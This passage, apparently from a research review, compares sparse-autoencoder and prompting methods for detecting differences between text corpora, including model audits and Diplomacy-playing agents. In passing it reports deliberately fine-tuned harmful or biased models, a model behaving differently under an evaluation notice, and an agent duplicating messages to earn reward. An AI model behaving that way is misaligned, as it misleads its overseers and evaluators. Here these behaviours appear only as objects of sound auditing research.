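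The mismatch matters most for Grok-4, because the paper's abstract presents that model's handling of ambiguity as the main example of what the method can discover. A chatbot can clarify an ambiguity by laying out several readings of a question, as Grok-4 did with the eggs. The hypothesis in the full list is about asking the user for more details, and a routine "let me know if you meant something else" might satisfy it. The claim that Grok-4 does this more than the nine other models holds with either number, but an estimate of how much more could be off by a factor of two.

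## Do later comparisons confirm the advantage?

In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues compared the SAE method with their own, stronger clustering pipeline, and the two performed almost equally well. In another 2026 study, of AI agents learning a board game, the SAE method did better on one test and prompting did better on another. The advantage that Jiang and colleagues reported seems to depend heavily on the choice of prompting method for comparison and on the scoring method.

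### Three pairs of models

Kempf and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used 1,000 prompts to generate hypotheses and another 500 to test them, on three pairs of models:

- Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, with and without fine-tuning that makes it give harmful advice
- Gemma, an open model from Google, with and without fine-tuning that makes it assume the user is a woman
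- the preview and stable releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose differences nobody had documented

The judge in the 2025 comparison read one reply at a time and answered yes or no. The new judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the prompt and both replies, and picks the reply that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. Its input doesn't show which model the hypothesis is about. The verdict J is 1 if the judge picks the reply that the hypothesis predicts, −1 if it picks the other one, and 0 if it picks neither.

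This judge can detect differences of degree. If one reply has eight emojis and the other has one, a yes-or-no judge marks both as yes, while the new judge can pick the first. However, its instructions push it towards making a choice by requiring several tie-breakers before it may answer "neither". They also give more weight to evidence from the whole reply than to small details, which may count against hypotheses about a single phrase or symbol, and the SAE method produces more of these hypotheses.

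The judge first screens out hypotheses that point to the wrong model, using the 1,000 prompts used for generation. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that remain. The judge then scores those hypotheses on the 500 new prompts.

### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues object that the verified difference mixes up two things: how often a property comes up, and how reliably it then points to the right model. They measure these separately:

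f(h) = the share of prompts on which J is not 0

acc(h) = the share of those prompts on which J is 1

The judge agrees with the hypothesis on a share f · acc of all prompts and contradicts it on a share f · (1 − acc). The verified difference is the first share minus the second:

V(h) = f · acc − f · (1 − acc) = f · (2 · acc − 1)

Very different hypotheses can therefore have the same score. For example, a verified difference of 0.1 could come from a hypothesis that applies to only one prompt in ten but always identifies the right model (f = 0.1, acc = 1), or from one that applies to every prompt but is only slightly better than chance (f = 1, acc = 0.55).

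The next table applies the formula to some of the paper's hypotheses, shown in shortened form. The Qwen hypotheses are about the fine-tuned model, and the Gemini ones are about the preview release.

| Models | Method | Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Verified difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Prompting | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4 |
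| Qwen | Prompting | Gives much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as a simple solution | 17.2% | 96.5% | 16.0 |
| Gemini | Prompting | Uses clear formatting, headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 35.0 |
| Gemini | Prompting | Uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 10.6 |
| Gemini | SAE | Uses headers and lists, especially in technical contexts | 72.4% | 78.7% | 41.6 |
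| Gemini | SAE | Uses Markdown table symbols | 9.2% | 95.7% | 8.4 |

Ranking the hypotheses by verified difference would put the first one last, although a developer would want to know about harmful advice before anything else in the table. But the evidence that the first hypothesis is perfectly accurate is weak, because its frequency of 3.4% is only 17 of the 500 prompts, and 17 correct verdicts out of 17 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%.

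The two hypotheses about tables can be checked against a direct count. Kempf and colleagues found Markdown tables in 0.7% of the stable release's replies and 13.9% of the preview's, a gap of 13.2 points. The judge's verdicts give gaps of 10.6 and 8.4 points, in the right range but somewhat low.

### A near tie, with one exception

For both fine-tuned models, the hypotheses from both methods averaged above 87% accuracy. For the two Gemini releases, the SAE method's hypotheses averaged 72.3% and those from prompting averaged 63.4%.

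Neither method had a consistently higher frequency. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 also rated from 1 to 5 how interesting each hypothesis would be if true. The averages were between 1.8 and 2.7, with a lot of overlap between the methods. Prompting usually had the higher acceptance rate, and its hypotheses were more abstract.

Only the Gemini comparison favours the SAE method. For a property that comes up on half of the prompts, the SAE method's accuracy of 72.3% means a verified difference of 22 points, while the other method's 63.4% means 13. This substantial gap appeared in the only pair without fine-tuning designed to create a difference. However, the paper points out that narrow claims are easier to judge correctly, so some of the gap may come from the SAE method's narrower hypotheses.

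The high accuracy on the fine-tuned models is less impressive because both write much shorter replies than the originals. A long reply will usually seem more detailed and better organised than a short one, so a single difference in length can produce many accurate hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis from the SAE method was that the original Gemma gives more structured explanations, with clearer transitions and section headers. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 97.9% and a frequency of 86.8%, but the difference it describes may be mostly a result of length.

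The averages are also less certain than the paper's confidence intervals suggest. The intervals treat each hypothesis as a separate observation, although several may describe the same habit. The SAE average for Gemma includes only 15 hypotheses.

### Why the result differs from the one in 2025

Several things changed between the two comparisons, most obviously the prompting method. The newer pipeline no longer uses LLM-C's fixed set of ten clusters, which sometimes combined opposite findings.

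The number of hypotheses also rose, from at most ten to 40. The SAE method starts from the latents with the largest gaps, so a longer list has to include smaller differences, which probably lowers the average.

A third change is that Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time. The SAE method's clearest advantage in 2025 was with ten chatbots, so the new results don't contradict that finding. Nobody seems to have tried the stronger pipeline on that many models, and it isn't obvious how well it would do, because its first step compares only two replies.

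Kempf and colleagues also changed the scoring by having Gemini rewrite the SAE hypotheses in the same format as the prompted ones, to reduce the effect of differences in style. A hypothesis could still combine separate properties, a problem that in 2025 mostly affected the prompted hypotheses. One SAE hypothesis is that the fine-tuned Qwen uses more pronouns that refer back to earlier subjects and also promotes aggressive growth strategies in business. The judge found it applicable on only 17 prompts and agreed with it on 14 of them.

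All of this changed at once, so one can't tell how much each change contributed. Running the new pipeline on the 2025 replies with the old judge and a limit of ten hypotheses would show how much of the original advantage came from weak baselines.

Studies also disagree about how much SAEs help in classifying texts. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which classifiers using SAE latents beat a baseline that used only the last token's activation. In another study, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank when the researchers added a baseline that uses the activations of many tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters, but they caution that it may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies may also differ in models, data and classifiers.

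### Missed differences and inconsistent judges

Frequency and accuracy are measured only on the hypotheses a method produces, so missing an important difference doesn't lower either score. In the Gemma comparison, both methods missed the assumption about the user's gender, which rarely showed up in replies to these prompts, but both still had an average accuracy above 87%.

To measure what a method misses, researchers need differences that they know about and that appear in the texts. Pope and colleagues created such differences by giving a model hidden personas, and their prompting pipeline detected the persona in every run. They also tested the pipeline where there was little to find, using a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses passed the statistical check when the prompts were about personality and values, but about 10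 of 50 passed when the prompts asked for a completion about a particular person or thing. The retrained model more often left blanks or got facts wrong.

This is good evidence that a prompting method can find a planted difference without reporting many false ones. But Pope and colleagues didn't run the SAE method on the same replies, so the test can't show which method misses more differences.

The judges are another source of error. While investigating the gender assumption, Kempf and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged two replies differently even though they contained nearly the same phrase about women's clothing. Random errors like this pull the measured accuracy of both methods towards 50%. They would distort the comparison only if the judge made more of them on one method's hypotheses. This is possible, because some properties are harder to recognise than others.

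### What changes as agents learn Diplomacy

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares the two approaches on much longer texts. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. They wanted to know how the model's behaviour changed over 25 training steps. Each document records one game from one agent's perspective and has about 50,000 tokens.

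The SAE method used Gemma 3 27B to read the text, with an SAE of about 262,000 latents. The team looked for latents whose activity rises or falls with the training step. They measured activity as a yes or no, and as the maximum, average or sum over the agent's own tokens. The sum, combined with a rank correlation, produced the highest share of hypotheses that held up. This makes sense for long documents, because a latent that fires on one token in 1,000 will be active somewhere in almost every game, so a yes or no provides little information.

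A language model then labelled the selected latents and rated how interesting they were. The team dropped the low-rated ones and had a model group the rest by similar behaviour. For example, four latents related to Napoleon became one group.

For the prompting method, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game in about 10,000 tokens, then combined 36 of these summaries from the same training step into one of the same length. This reduced about 1.8 million tokens of play to 10,000. Claude Opus 4.5 read the combined summaries for all the steps and wrote hypotheses about what had changed.

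The team evaluated the hypotheses in three ways:

| Source of hypotheses | Expert rating: helpful | Expert rating: clear | Passed the test with judge models | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by language models | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of latents | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single latents | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 | not tested |

The experts were three developers of the Diplomacy training environment, who didn't know which method had produced each hypothesis. They rated the summary-based hypotheses slightly above the groups of latents. The groups of latents did far better in the other two tests.

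In the test with judge models, the judges saw two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to tell which was which. They did this with and without a hypothesis, which was meant to pass if it helped them choose correctly.

The way the team chose the excerpts weakens this test. For a hypothesis that some behaviour increases, the team took the late excerpt from a passage where the relevant latent was active, but chose the early excerpt at random. Even if the behaviour were equally common throughout training, the late excerpt would show it and the early one usually wouldn't, so a judge that relies on the hypothesis would get the right answer. Passing the test therefore shows that a reader can recognise the behaviour in a short excerpt, but is weak evidence that the behaviour became more common.

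The team also tried choosing both excerpts at random, and the SAE method then had no advantage. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points with the summary-based hypotheses and 7.0 with the SAE features. The paper doesn't specify whether these features were single latents or groups.

Short excerpts are also a poor test of broad hypotheses. "Increasing risk tolerance" may be true of whole games but impossible to see in 250 tokens. The latents respond to things visible in a few words, such as royal titles or a "Wait" when the agent corrects itself.

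The pass counts are hard to interpret. The paper gives p-values for three example summary-based hypotheses, all above 0.6, far from statistical significance. Yet the same table counts three summary-based hypotheses as significant. These may be different from the three examples, but the paper doesn't explain this.

### Whether people could use the findings

In the third test, 32 volunteers answered the same question. Without a hypothesis, they identified the later excerpt 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised this to 100%, and one about imperial role-play raised it to 83%. Of the summary-based hypotheses, only the one about a growing focus on opposing Germany helped, raising accuracy to 89%.

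Many hypotheses made people less accurate. Accuracy fell to 20% with the SAE hypothesis about negotiating in foreign languages, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. The simple average over all hypotheses was 57% for the groups of latents and 32% for the summaries.

The SAE method does better on these averages, but the results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. The study collected 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. If half of those responses came from questions that showed a hypothesis, each hypothesis got about eight responses. Someone who guesses eight times will get two or fewer right about one time in seven.

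In the expert ratings, the developers liked the summary-based hypotheses best, but these did worst when people had to apply them. Kempf and colleagues had language models score how interesting each hypothesis was, and those scores may be an equally poor guide to whether people can use the hypothesis.

The Diplomacy team also tested the SAE findings in games. They added ten findings to the instructions of an agent without Diplomacy training, and its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper describes ten games with the added instructions and ten without, and reports a p-value of 0.006. But the reported averages and spreads give that p-value only with 20 games in each condition. With ten, it is about 0.05. The team didn't test the summary-based hypotheses this way, so the experiment doesn't show that SAE findings make better advice than those hypotheses.

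Latents do have one practical advantage in this setting, since they can be plotted over time. The rewards of a successful and a failed training run diverged at step 9, but a latent linked to the command for ending a phase of the game diverged at step 6. In the successful run, the team also noticed latents for duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries. The agent earned a small reward for each message but nothing for diary entries, so the habit of duplicating messages seems to have spread to the diary. A simple text search confirmed both trends, but it required knowing what to search for.

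### Other evidence from 2026

In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), a prompting-based system called ExperiGen outperformed a different kind of SAE method, HypotheSAEs, at finding hypotheses that predict a label, such as how memorable an image is. ExperiGen uses one language model to propose hypotheses and another to test them. HypotheSAEs, which Xu and colleagues build on, uses one embedding per document.

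ExperiGen had the highest accuracy in 9 of 10 combinations of task and test set, and was 6% to 17% more accurate, in relative terms, than the other hypothesis generators. Both systems used Qwen3-32B to write hypotheses. The result is relevant because comparing two corpora is a special case of this task, with the corpus as the label. But it provides little evidence about an SAE that reads every token, because a single embedding can easily lose a detail that appears once in a long document.

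The test by Xu and colleagues on bills whose differences reverse over time points the other way, since prompting recovered few of those differences.

Outside research on comparing texts, the usual argument for SAEs is that they show what happens inside a model. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends such methods for finding intentions that don't show in a model's output, or for explaining how a behaviour arises. Neither reason applies when a Llama model reads replies by Grok or speeches by senators. In that case, an SAE is worth using only if it finds differences in the text that a prompted model would miss.

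The prompting methods in these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may improve their results. The SAE method would also gain from better models for labelling and merging, but its reader and dictionary would stay the same. It is unclear how much a stronger model helps. *Hodoscope* (2026) looks for misbehaviour in AI agents by summarising their actions, embedding the summaries and comparing how densely they cluster. With its usual models, the first confirmed problem was among the top three results in all three test settings. With a weaker summariser, GPT-4o-mini, and a different embedding model, it was among the top four.

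## Which subtle differences does each method catch or miss?

A difference between two corpora can be subtle because it is fine-grained (such as a preference for one punctuation mark over another), rare, spread so thinly over a document that no single sentence shows it, or implicit, meaning the text never states it. So far, the SAE method looks better at catching fine-grained differences, and prompting looks better at catching spread-out ones. The evidence on rare differences is mixed, and both methods missed the one implicit trait that researchers planted in a model.

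### Fine-grained differences

In the comparison by Kempf and colleagues, both methods found that the preview release of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite uses tables far more often than the stable release. The prompting method produced the hypothesis that the preview release uses tables to present organised information. The SAE method produced a hypothesis about the pipe (|) and hyphen characters that make up a Markdown table.

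To measure this contrast, the team had three language models rate how abstract each hypothesis is, from 1 to 5. A 1 means the hypothesis is about specific words or punctuation marks, a 3 means it is about sentence or paragraph structure, and a 5 means it is about something as broad as a general attitude towards the user. The hypotheses in the table scored 3.0 for prompting and 1.33 for the SAE method. Across the three pairs of models, average scores ranged from 3.8 to 4.3 for prompting and from 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. The gap was widest for the two Gemma models, where prompting averaged 4.17 and the SAE method averaged 2.71.

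The SAE method found that the preview release uses more mathematical symbols and formulas, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies with LaTeX equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. The prompting method captured this only indirectly, in hypotheses that the stable release lacked advanced formatting.

But some of the detail is useless. One SAE hypothesis about the Qwen model with harmful fine-tuning is that it uses more connecting words, such as "as", "or" and "and", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. Only the harmful actions matter here. The prompting method's simpler hypothesis is that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice.

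The instructions may partly explain the gap in abstraction. In the original SAE method, Gemini has to make each hypothesis specific enough that a reply without the property can't be mistaken for one that has it. Kempf and colleagues followed that method closely, so they probably kept this instruction. Different wording might have produced broader hypotheses from the same latents.

Still, an experiment without an SAE suggests that any method that starts from single tokens will tend to find small differences. Kempf and colleagues fed one model's replies to both models and compared, at each position, the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next tokens. They scored each position as

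score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The entropies H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is about the next token. Dividing by them favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. The team then had each model continue the text 20 times from the highest-scoring positions, and a language model described how the continuations differed.

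Most of the differences the experiment found were in formatting. For example, when each release was prompted 20 times for an anniversary message, the preview release always began its list of options with a Markdown heading, while the stable release always used bold text. The experiment found no differences in reasoning or tone.

### Are the garbled characters real?

Jiang and colleagues found GPT-OSS-120B's 35.4-point lead in garbled characters only with the SAE method. Gemini processed the same replies for the prompting baselines but did not report the difference. It may have treated the characters as noise, or it may have included them in its notes and then dropped them when it condensed those notes into ten hypotheses.

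The example in the SAE hypothesis looks like the remains of \u00e2, a code for the letter "â", which often appears when software misreads text. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, curly quotation marks, long dashes and several unusual kinds of space each take up three bytes and start with the same one. A program that treats every byte as a separate character typically shows that first byte as "â".

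If this is what happened, the finding could still reflect a real difference in how GPT-OSS writes. If the team collected every chatbot's replies with the same software, it would have garbled these characters for all of them, and GPT-OSS would stand out only if it used them more often than the others. But if GPT-OSS's replies came through a different service, the whole gap could be a data collection error.

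The broken codes could also have come from the model or the service running it. In *GPT-4o returning malformed Unicode like \u0000e6 instead of æ*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes getting broken codes in place of Danish letters before their own software had processed the reply. That is one report about a different model, so it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

The judge reads the same stored text as the SAE, so identifying the cause would require the original replies or new ones from another service. The finding is useful even if the cause is the team's software, since a researcher would want to fix the data before comparing anything else.

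### Rare differences

The SAE method's fixed cutoff of 0.03 is strict for rare latents, and it excludes any property that appears in 2% of one corpus and never in the other. A property that appears in 4% of one corpus passes the cutoff but may still be left off the list, which has only 200 places.

Rare properties tend to rank low even when the evidence for them is strong, because the method ranks latents by the size of the gap between how often they fire in each corpus. Suppose each corpus has 1,000 documents. One latent fires in 4% of corpus A and never in corpus B, and another fires in 60% of A and 50% of B. The first gap is about 6.4 standard errors and the second about 4.5, so the first is less likely to be due to chance, but it ranks lower because it is 0.04 rather than 0.10. If 200 latents have gaps above 0.04, which is likely when the corpora differ in length or topic, the rare latent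 is not passed to Gemini.

Prompting has no such cutoff, but it catches a rare property only if the model mentions it, which is more likely when the property is striking. The hypothesis about Qwen's harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, but dangerous advice is the kind of difference a language model would mention when comparing two replies. It would be less likely to mention a rare but bland habit, such as an unusual way of writing dates.

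The test in which Jiang and colleagues planted odd combinations of traits in a corpus gives some indirect evidence on rare properties. In a larger version of it, they used 10,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and planted three kinds of text:

- Croatian text with lots of emojis
- discussions of baseball rules in slang
- conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone

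The third kind contains two combinations, economics with an academic tone and economics with a conservative slant. For the prompting baseline, the team split the corpus into ten batches of 1,000 texts and asked a language model for up to ten surprising correlations in each. The table shows the number of batches in which the model found each combination, for each planted share of the corpus.

| Planted combination | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
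|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The model missed the planted texts at 0.2%, which is unsurprising because a batch contains only about two of them. At 1%, a batch contains about ten, but the model still found the Croatian texts in only one batch.

The SAE approach looked for pairs of latents that often fire in the same documents but have labels with unrelated meanings. It measured co-occurrence with NPMI, as in the study of successive OpenAI models. The planted combinations appeared among the resulting pairs and made up a larger share as the number of planted texts grew.

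This comparison favours the SAE in two ways. The prompted model could give only ten answers per batch, while the SAE's list of pairs had no such limit. Jiang and colleagues also found the relevant pairs by searching the labels for words such as "Croatian", "Slavic" and "emoji". Someone who didn't know what was planted would have to read through the list, which they acknowledge takes some manual effort.

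The bigger problem is that the test finds traits that occur together within one corpus, not differences between two. NPMI doesn't penalise rarity, so two latents that fire only in the same 0.5% of documents have an NPMI of 1, the highest possible value. If one corpus contained those documents and the other didn't, each latent's firing rate would differ by only 0.005, far below the cutoff. The test therefore suggests that an SAE can register rare properties, but the SAE method for comparing corpora would discard them. Ranking latents by the gap measured in standard errors, instead of the raw gap, would keep more of them.

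The same approach also found a real pattern that prompting missed. In 10,000 examples used to train the chatbot Tulu 3, latents for maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompt tended to occur with latents for hope in the reply, because many maths solutions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A prompted model made 100 suggestions about the same data, but none mentioned this pattern. Jiang and colleagues then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it.

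### Differences spread over a whole document

The fine-tuned Qwen model's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. Only the prompting method reported this large difference. It gave Gemini both replies side by side, so Gemini could easily detect that one was much shorter. The SAE processes one reply at a time, and no single token in a short reply shows that the reply is short.

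Length affects the latents only by raising the firing rates of many unrelated ones. Each gets a label about its own subject, so none of the labels is about length.

With Gemma, the SAE method partly succeeded. One of its hypotheses was that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers or summaries, followed immediately by the end-of-text token. The judge decided that this applied to 33% of the prompts, compared with 83% for the prompting method's plainer hypothesis about shorter replies. Counting tokens finds a difference in length more easily and reliably than either method.

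A search experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows the same weakness. Their SAE search takes a description of a property, finds latents with similar labels, and ranks 10,000 texts by how strongly those latents activate. The rival search has a language model write phrases that fit the description, then ranks the texts by how similar their embeddings are to those of the phrases. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when matching texts rank near the top.

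On chatbot replies, the SAE search did slightly better overall than the rival method. But for brevity it scored 0.43 against the rival's 0.66, one of its three worst results by comparison. The best-matching latent was labeled "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses". Such requests use particular words, which a brief reply need not contain.

Invented facts are another difference that only prompting reported, for both Qwen and Gemma. A made-up date looks much like a real one, so the wording alone is not enough to tell whether a claim is true. A language model can compare the claim with facts learned in training, or with the other reply, which may contradict it.

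However, the evidence for these findings is weaker than for those about length. When the judge thought a hypothesis applied, it agreed with the Qwen one in 71% of cases and the Gemma one in 72%. It was also told to use only the texts and no outside knowledge, so it could not recognise many invented facts. The fine-tuned models may well invent more facts, but these figures are a poor measure of how much more.

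Spread-out differences are even harder to find in long documents, such as the records of the Diplomacy games. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found broad changes through language model summaries, including coordinated alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with the game's tools. Local changes, such as ultimatums and formal alliance proposals, showed up in the latents.

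The set-up explains much of this split. The reader model received the games in overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens, each about 2% of a typical game, so no latent could respond to an alliance that formed over many turns. The team also excluded the tools' responses when it counted latents, and many of the mistakes would appear in those responses.

The summaries lost a different kind of information. Each combined summary had fewer than 300 tokens per game, which can be enough to describe a pattern of alliances but is probably too few to show a habit of using royal titles.

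### Implicit differences

A text can show a property without mentioning it, as when a chatbot gets stuck repeating the same phrase. In the search experiment, embeddings did badly on this property, with an average precision of 0.13 compared with 0.53 for the SAE. Searching by the embedding of the description itself returned texts that discuss loops, while the SAE search returned texts that contain them, such as a French passage that keeps repeating "de la peur".

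Embedding search is a weaker baseline than a prompted model, which can detect repetitive text. Kempf and colleagues found with both methods they compared that the fine-tuned Gemma repeats itself more than the original. An implicit property therefore isn't necessarily hard to find if it leaves clear traces in the text.

Other researchers had trained that Gemma model to hold a hidden assumption that the user is a woman, and neither method found it. To learn why, Kempf and colleagues first checked that the training had worked, using questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" The model did assume a female user in its answers.

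Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated how likely each of the 1,000 prompts used for the comparison was to reveal an assumption about the user's gender. Only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. The team collected 200 new replies from each model to each of these 57 prompts, and two judge models checked whether the replies assumed a female user. The two compared models each did so in fewer than 7% of replies, with no significant difference between them. If anything, the original model made the assumption more often.

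A larger check, using 513 prompts with the highest rating selected from nearly 20,000, also found no significant difference. Even when the trait appeared, it was inconsistent. Asked for a travel guide section on staying safe in Morocco, the fine-tuned model assumed a female user in 30% of its replies. One reply began a piece of advice with "As a woman", while another gave similar advice without mentioning gender.

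By a rough calculation, there was little to find. If 7% of the replies to 57 suitable prompts assumed a female user, that would be about four replies out of 1,000. The SAE method's cutoff requires a difference of more than 30 replies. Four replies would hardly form a cluster in the prompting method either, especially if the original model produced about as many.

The failure therefore has more to do with the prompts than with the two methods. Both methods might have detected the assumption if the prompts had included questions about clothes, dating and health. An agent that writes its own prompts, like Google DeepMind's, could also have found it if it had asked such questions.

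Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to Gemma's internals might also have revealed the assumption. An SAE trained on Gemma might help, but one trained on a Llama model that reads Gemma's text wouldn't, because Llama's activations reflect only that text.

### Properties missing from the dictionary

The SAE method can only find properties that its latents respond to. For example, the small Gemma SAE missed the Croatian texts, and none of its roughly 16,000 latents had a label containing "Croatian" or "Slavic". It also found none of the other planted combinations, while the Gemma SAE with about 65,000 latents found some of them, along with many irrelevant pairs.

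The SAE might still detect Croatian even if none of its latents has a label that mentions it. A latent for foreign languages in general might fire on Croatian text, and new labels based on the two corpora might then mention Croatian. But if that latent also fired on Finnish, it couldn't distinguish a corpus with Croatian texts from one with equally many Finnish texts.

Other gaps in the dictionary are deliberate. Goodfire removed toxic features from the Llama SAE, but only a small share of its latents. Jiang and colleagues quote Goodfire as having removed "a significant portion of harmful features", but that phrase comes from a Goodfire post about an SAE for a smaller Llama model. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 30% of the latents were removed from an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3.5% from the SAE used here. Most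 of the harmful features removed were about graphic descriptions of crimes.

Many latents for harmful content remain, including the hundreds labelled as offensive requests, and the SAE method also detected the fine-tuned Qwen model's harmful advice with this dictionary. The removed latents are more likely to matter when comparing, for example, two collections of crime fiction where one is much more graphic.

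Such a gap may appear in the search experiment. On texts from the Pile, the SAE search scored 0.06 for sexually explicit content, while the embedding search scored 0.44. But the SAE still had a latent labelled "Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages", so the removal of features may not be the main cause. That latent might respond only to erotic stories and miss other explicit text. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the removed features, which they could use to test whether the removal lowered the score.

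A prompted model can name any property it can put into words, including graphic violence or a comparison such as "shorter than the other reply". A sparse autoencoder has a fixed list of latents, and Jiang and colleagues describe the trade-off: a fixed list is less expressive but easier to add up over many documents. A script can count the documents that activate an emoji latent, because the latent is the same in every document. A prompted model might write "uses emojis" about one reply, "playful symbols" about another and "informal tone" about a third, so a later step has to work out whether these mean the same thing.

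Although the model is free to name any property, it can also overlook one or treat it as unimportant, as may have happened with the garbled characters.

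## Can the description of a latent be trusted?

In the made-up comparison of two chatbots, latent 101 was active in 520 of A's 1,000 replies and 180 of B's, and its new label was "Offers of further help at the end of a reply". The counts are measurements that anyone with the same SAE can repeat, but the label is an inference from ten replies in which the latent was active and ten in which it was not. "The phrase 'let me know'" might fit those twenty replies just as well, but only the first label covers a reply that ends with "Want a shorter version?" A difference in firing rates can therefore be real even when the explanation for it is wrong.

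### Latents that seem to detect reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of this kind. They compared 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning, about either hard maths problems or general questions, with 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, all cut to 64 tokens. Much as the SAE method does, they recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They kept the 100 latents whose average highest activation differed most between the two corpora, measured in standard deviations. Other researchers have treated latents chosen this way as detectors of reasoning.

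The first test was token injection. For each latent, the team found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted a few into ordinary texts in several ways, such as putting three at the start or replacing random words. If a latent detects reasoning, adding "wait" to a passage about gardening shouldn't activate it.

The team ran 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning texts or the way of ranking latents. In the 14 main ones, 45% to 90% of the chosen latents responded to the inserted tokens, meaning that their average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a low threshold. Only 23% to 66% responded strongly, with a rise of at least 0.8, and in two older Gemma models, tested separately, at most 8% did. In the configuration closest to the SAE method, which ranked latents by how much more often they fire on reasoning texts,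 96 of 100 latents responded, 65 of them strongly.

For latents that didn't respond, the team used a paraphrase test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what a latent detects, then wrote texts that fit the guess but contained no reasoning. It also reworded reasoning texts that had activated the latent, keeping their meaning. One latent was active on a text that works out how many stickers Jane has left and on a text about stocking a break room that used words like "effectively", "thoroughly" and "first". It was inactive on a plain statement that Jane starts with 7 stickers, gives away 4 and keeps the difference. Gemini concluded that the latent detects a first-person style of describing one's steps.

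None of the latents tested this way, including 248 in the main configurations, met the team's criteria for a reasoning feature. However, the test is strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so the result shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are in ordinary text. Some paraphrases also change more than the wording. The plain statement about Jane's stickers gives the method without showing anyone thinking it through, so a latent for thinking aloud should not activate on it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents.

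### Why sparsity favours stable cues

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why an SAE would pick up cues like "wait". Suppose every reasoning text contains this cue, while everything else about the reasoning varies from text to text. The cue has a single direction in activation space, with strength 1. The rest also has a total strength of about 1, but spread over 100 directions, so each gets only about 0.1.

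The sparsity penalty effectively subtracts a fixed amount from every latent and sets the latent to zero if nothing is left. If that amount is 0.3, the latent for the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, while nearly all the others drop to zero. By the paper's formula, less than 0.3% of the varied part's squared strength survives. An SAE that keeps only the K largest latents has a similar bias, because the cue is stronger than almost any single direction in the varied part.

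This argument assumes that the dictionary has a perfect latent for every direction, so better training wouldn't solve the problem. But it also assumes that the variation has no pattern. Real reasoning has recurring steps, such as checking an answer, and some of these may be strong enough to get their own latents.

### A cue is still a difference

A latent that detects "wait" is a correct finding for someone comparing two corpora if one contains the word more often, even if it disappoints someone studying how a model reasons. It would be wrong to describe it as a latent for reflection or careful thought. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a test has to fit the claim, and that a latent for a word doesn't have to keep activating when that word is replaced.

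In the table of findings for their coding comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that Gemini shows more "structured thinking" when it gets the evaluation notice. The example reply begins with "The problem describes" and continues with "We are given". Ma and colleagues found that phrases such as "We are given" and "The problem asks" can activate supposed reasoning latents in texts without any reasoning. We can safely conclude that Gemini restates the problem more often, but the claim about structured thinking needs evidence that the replies are also better structured in other ways.

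The judge may not catch this mistake. When asked whether a reply shows structured thinking, it may count the phrase "We are given" as evidence. It would then confirm the broad claim because of the same phrase that activated the latent.

### Labels that don't fit the corpus

A label can also be too broad or too narrow for the texts that activate the latent. For example, a latent labeled "dogs" might activate only on texts about terriers.

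Other labels describe how the latent behaves in a different kind of text. In one search test, Jiang and colleagues looked for short stories with a robot or AI character. The best-matching latent was labelled "References to artificial intelligence as a technology or concept", but a story can include a robot without discussing AI as a technology. The SAE search scored 0.27, compared with 0.58 for the embedding search. When the team relabelled all latents using chatbot conversations and texts from the Pile, search improved on datasets similar to those texts.

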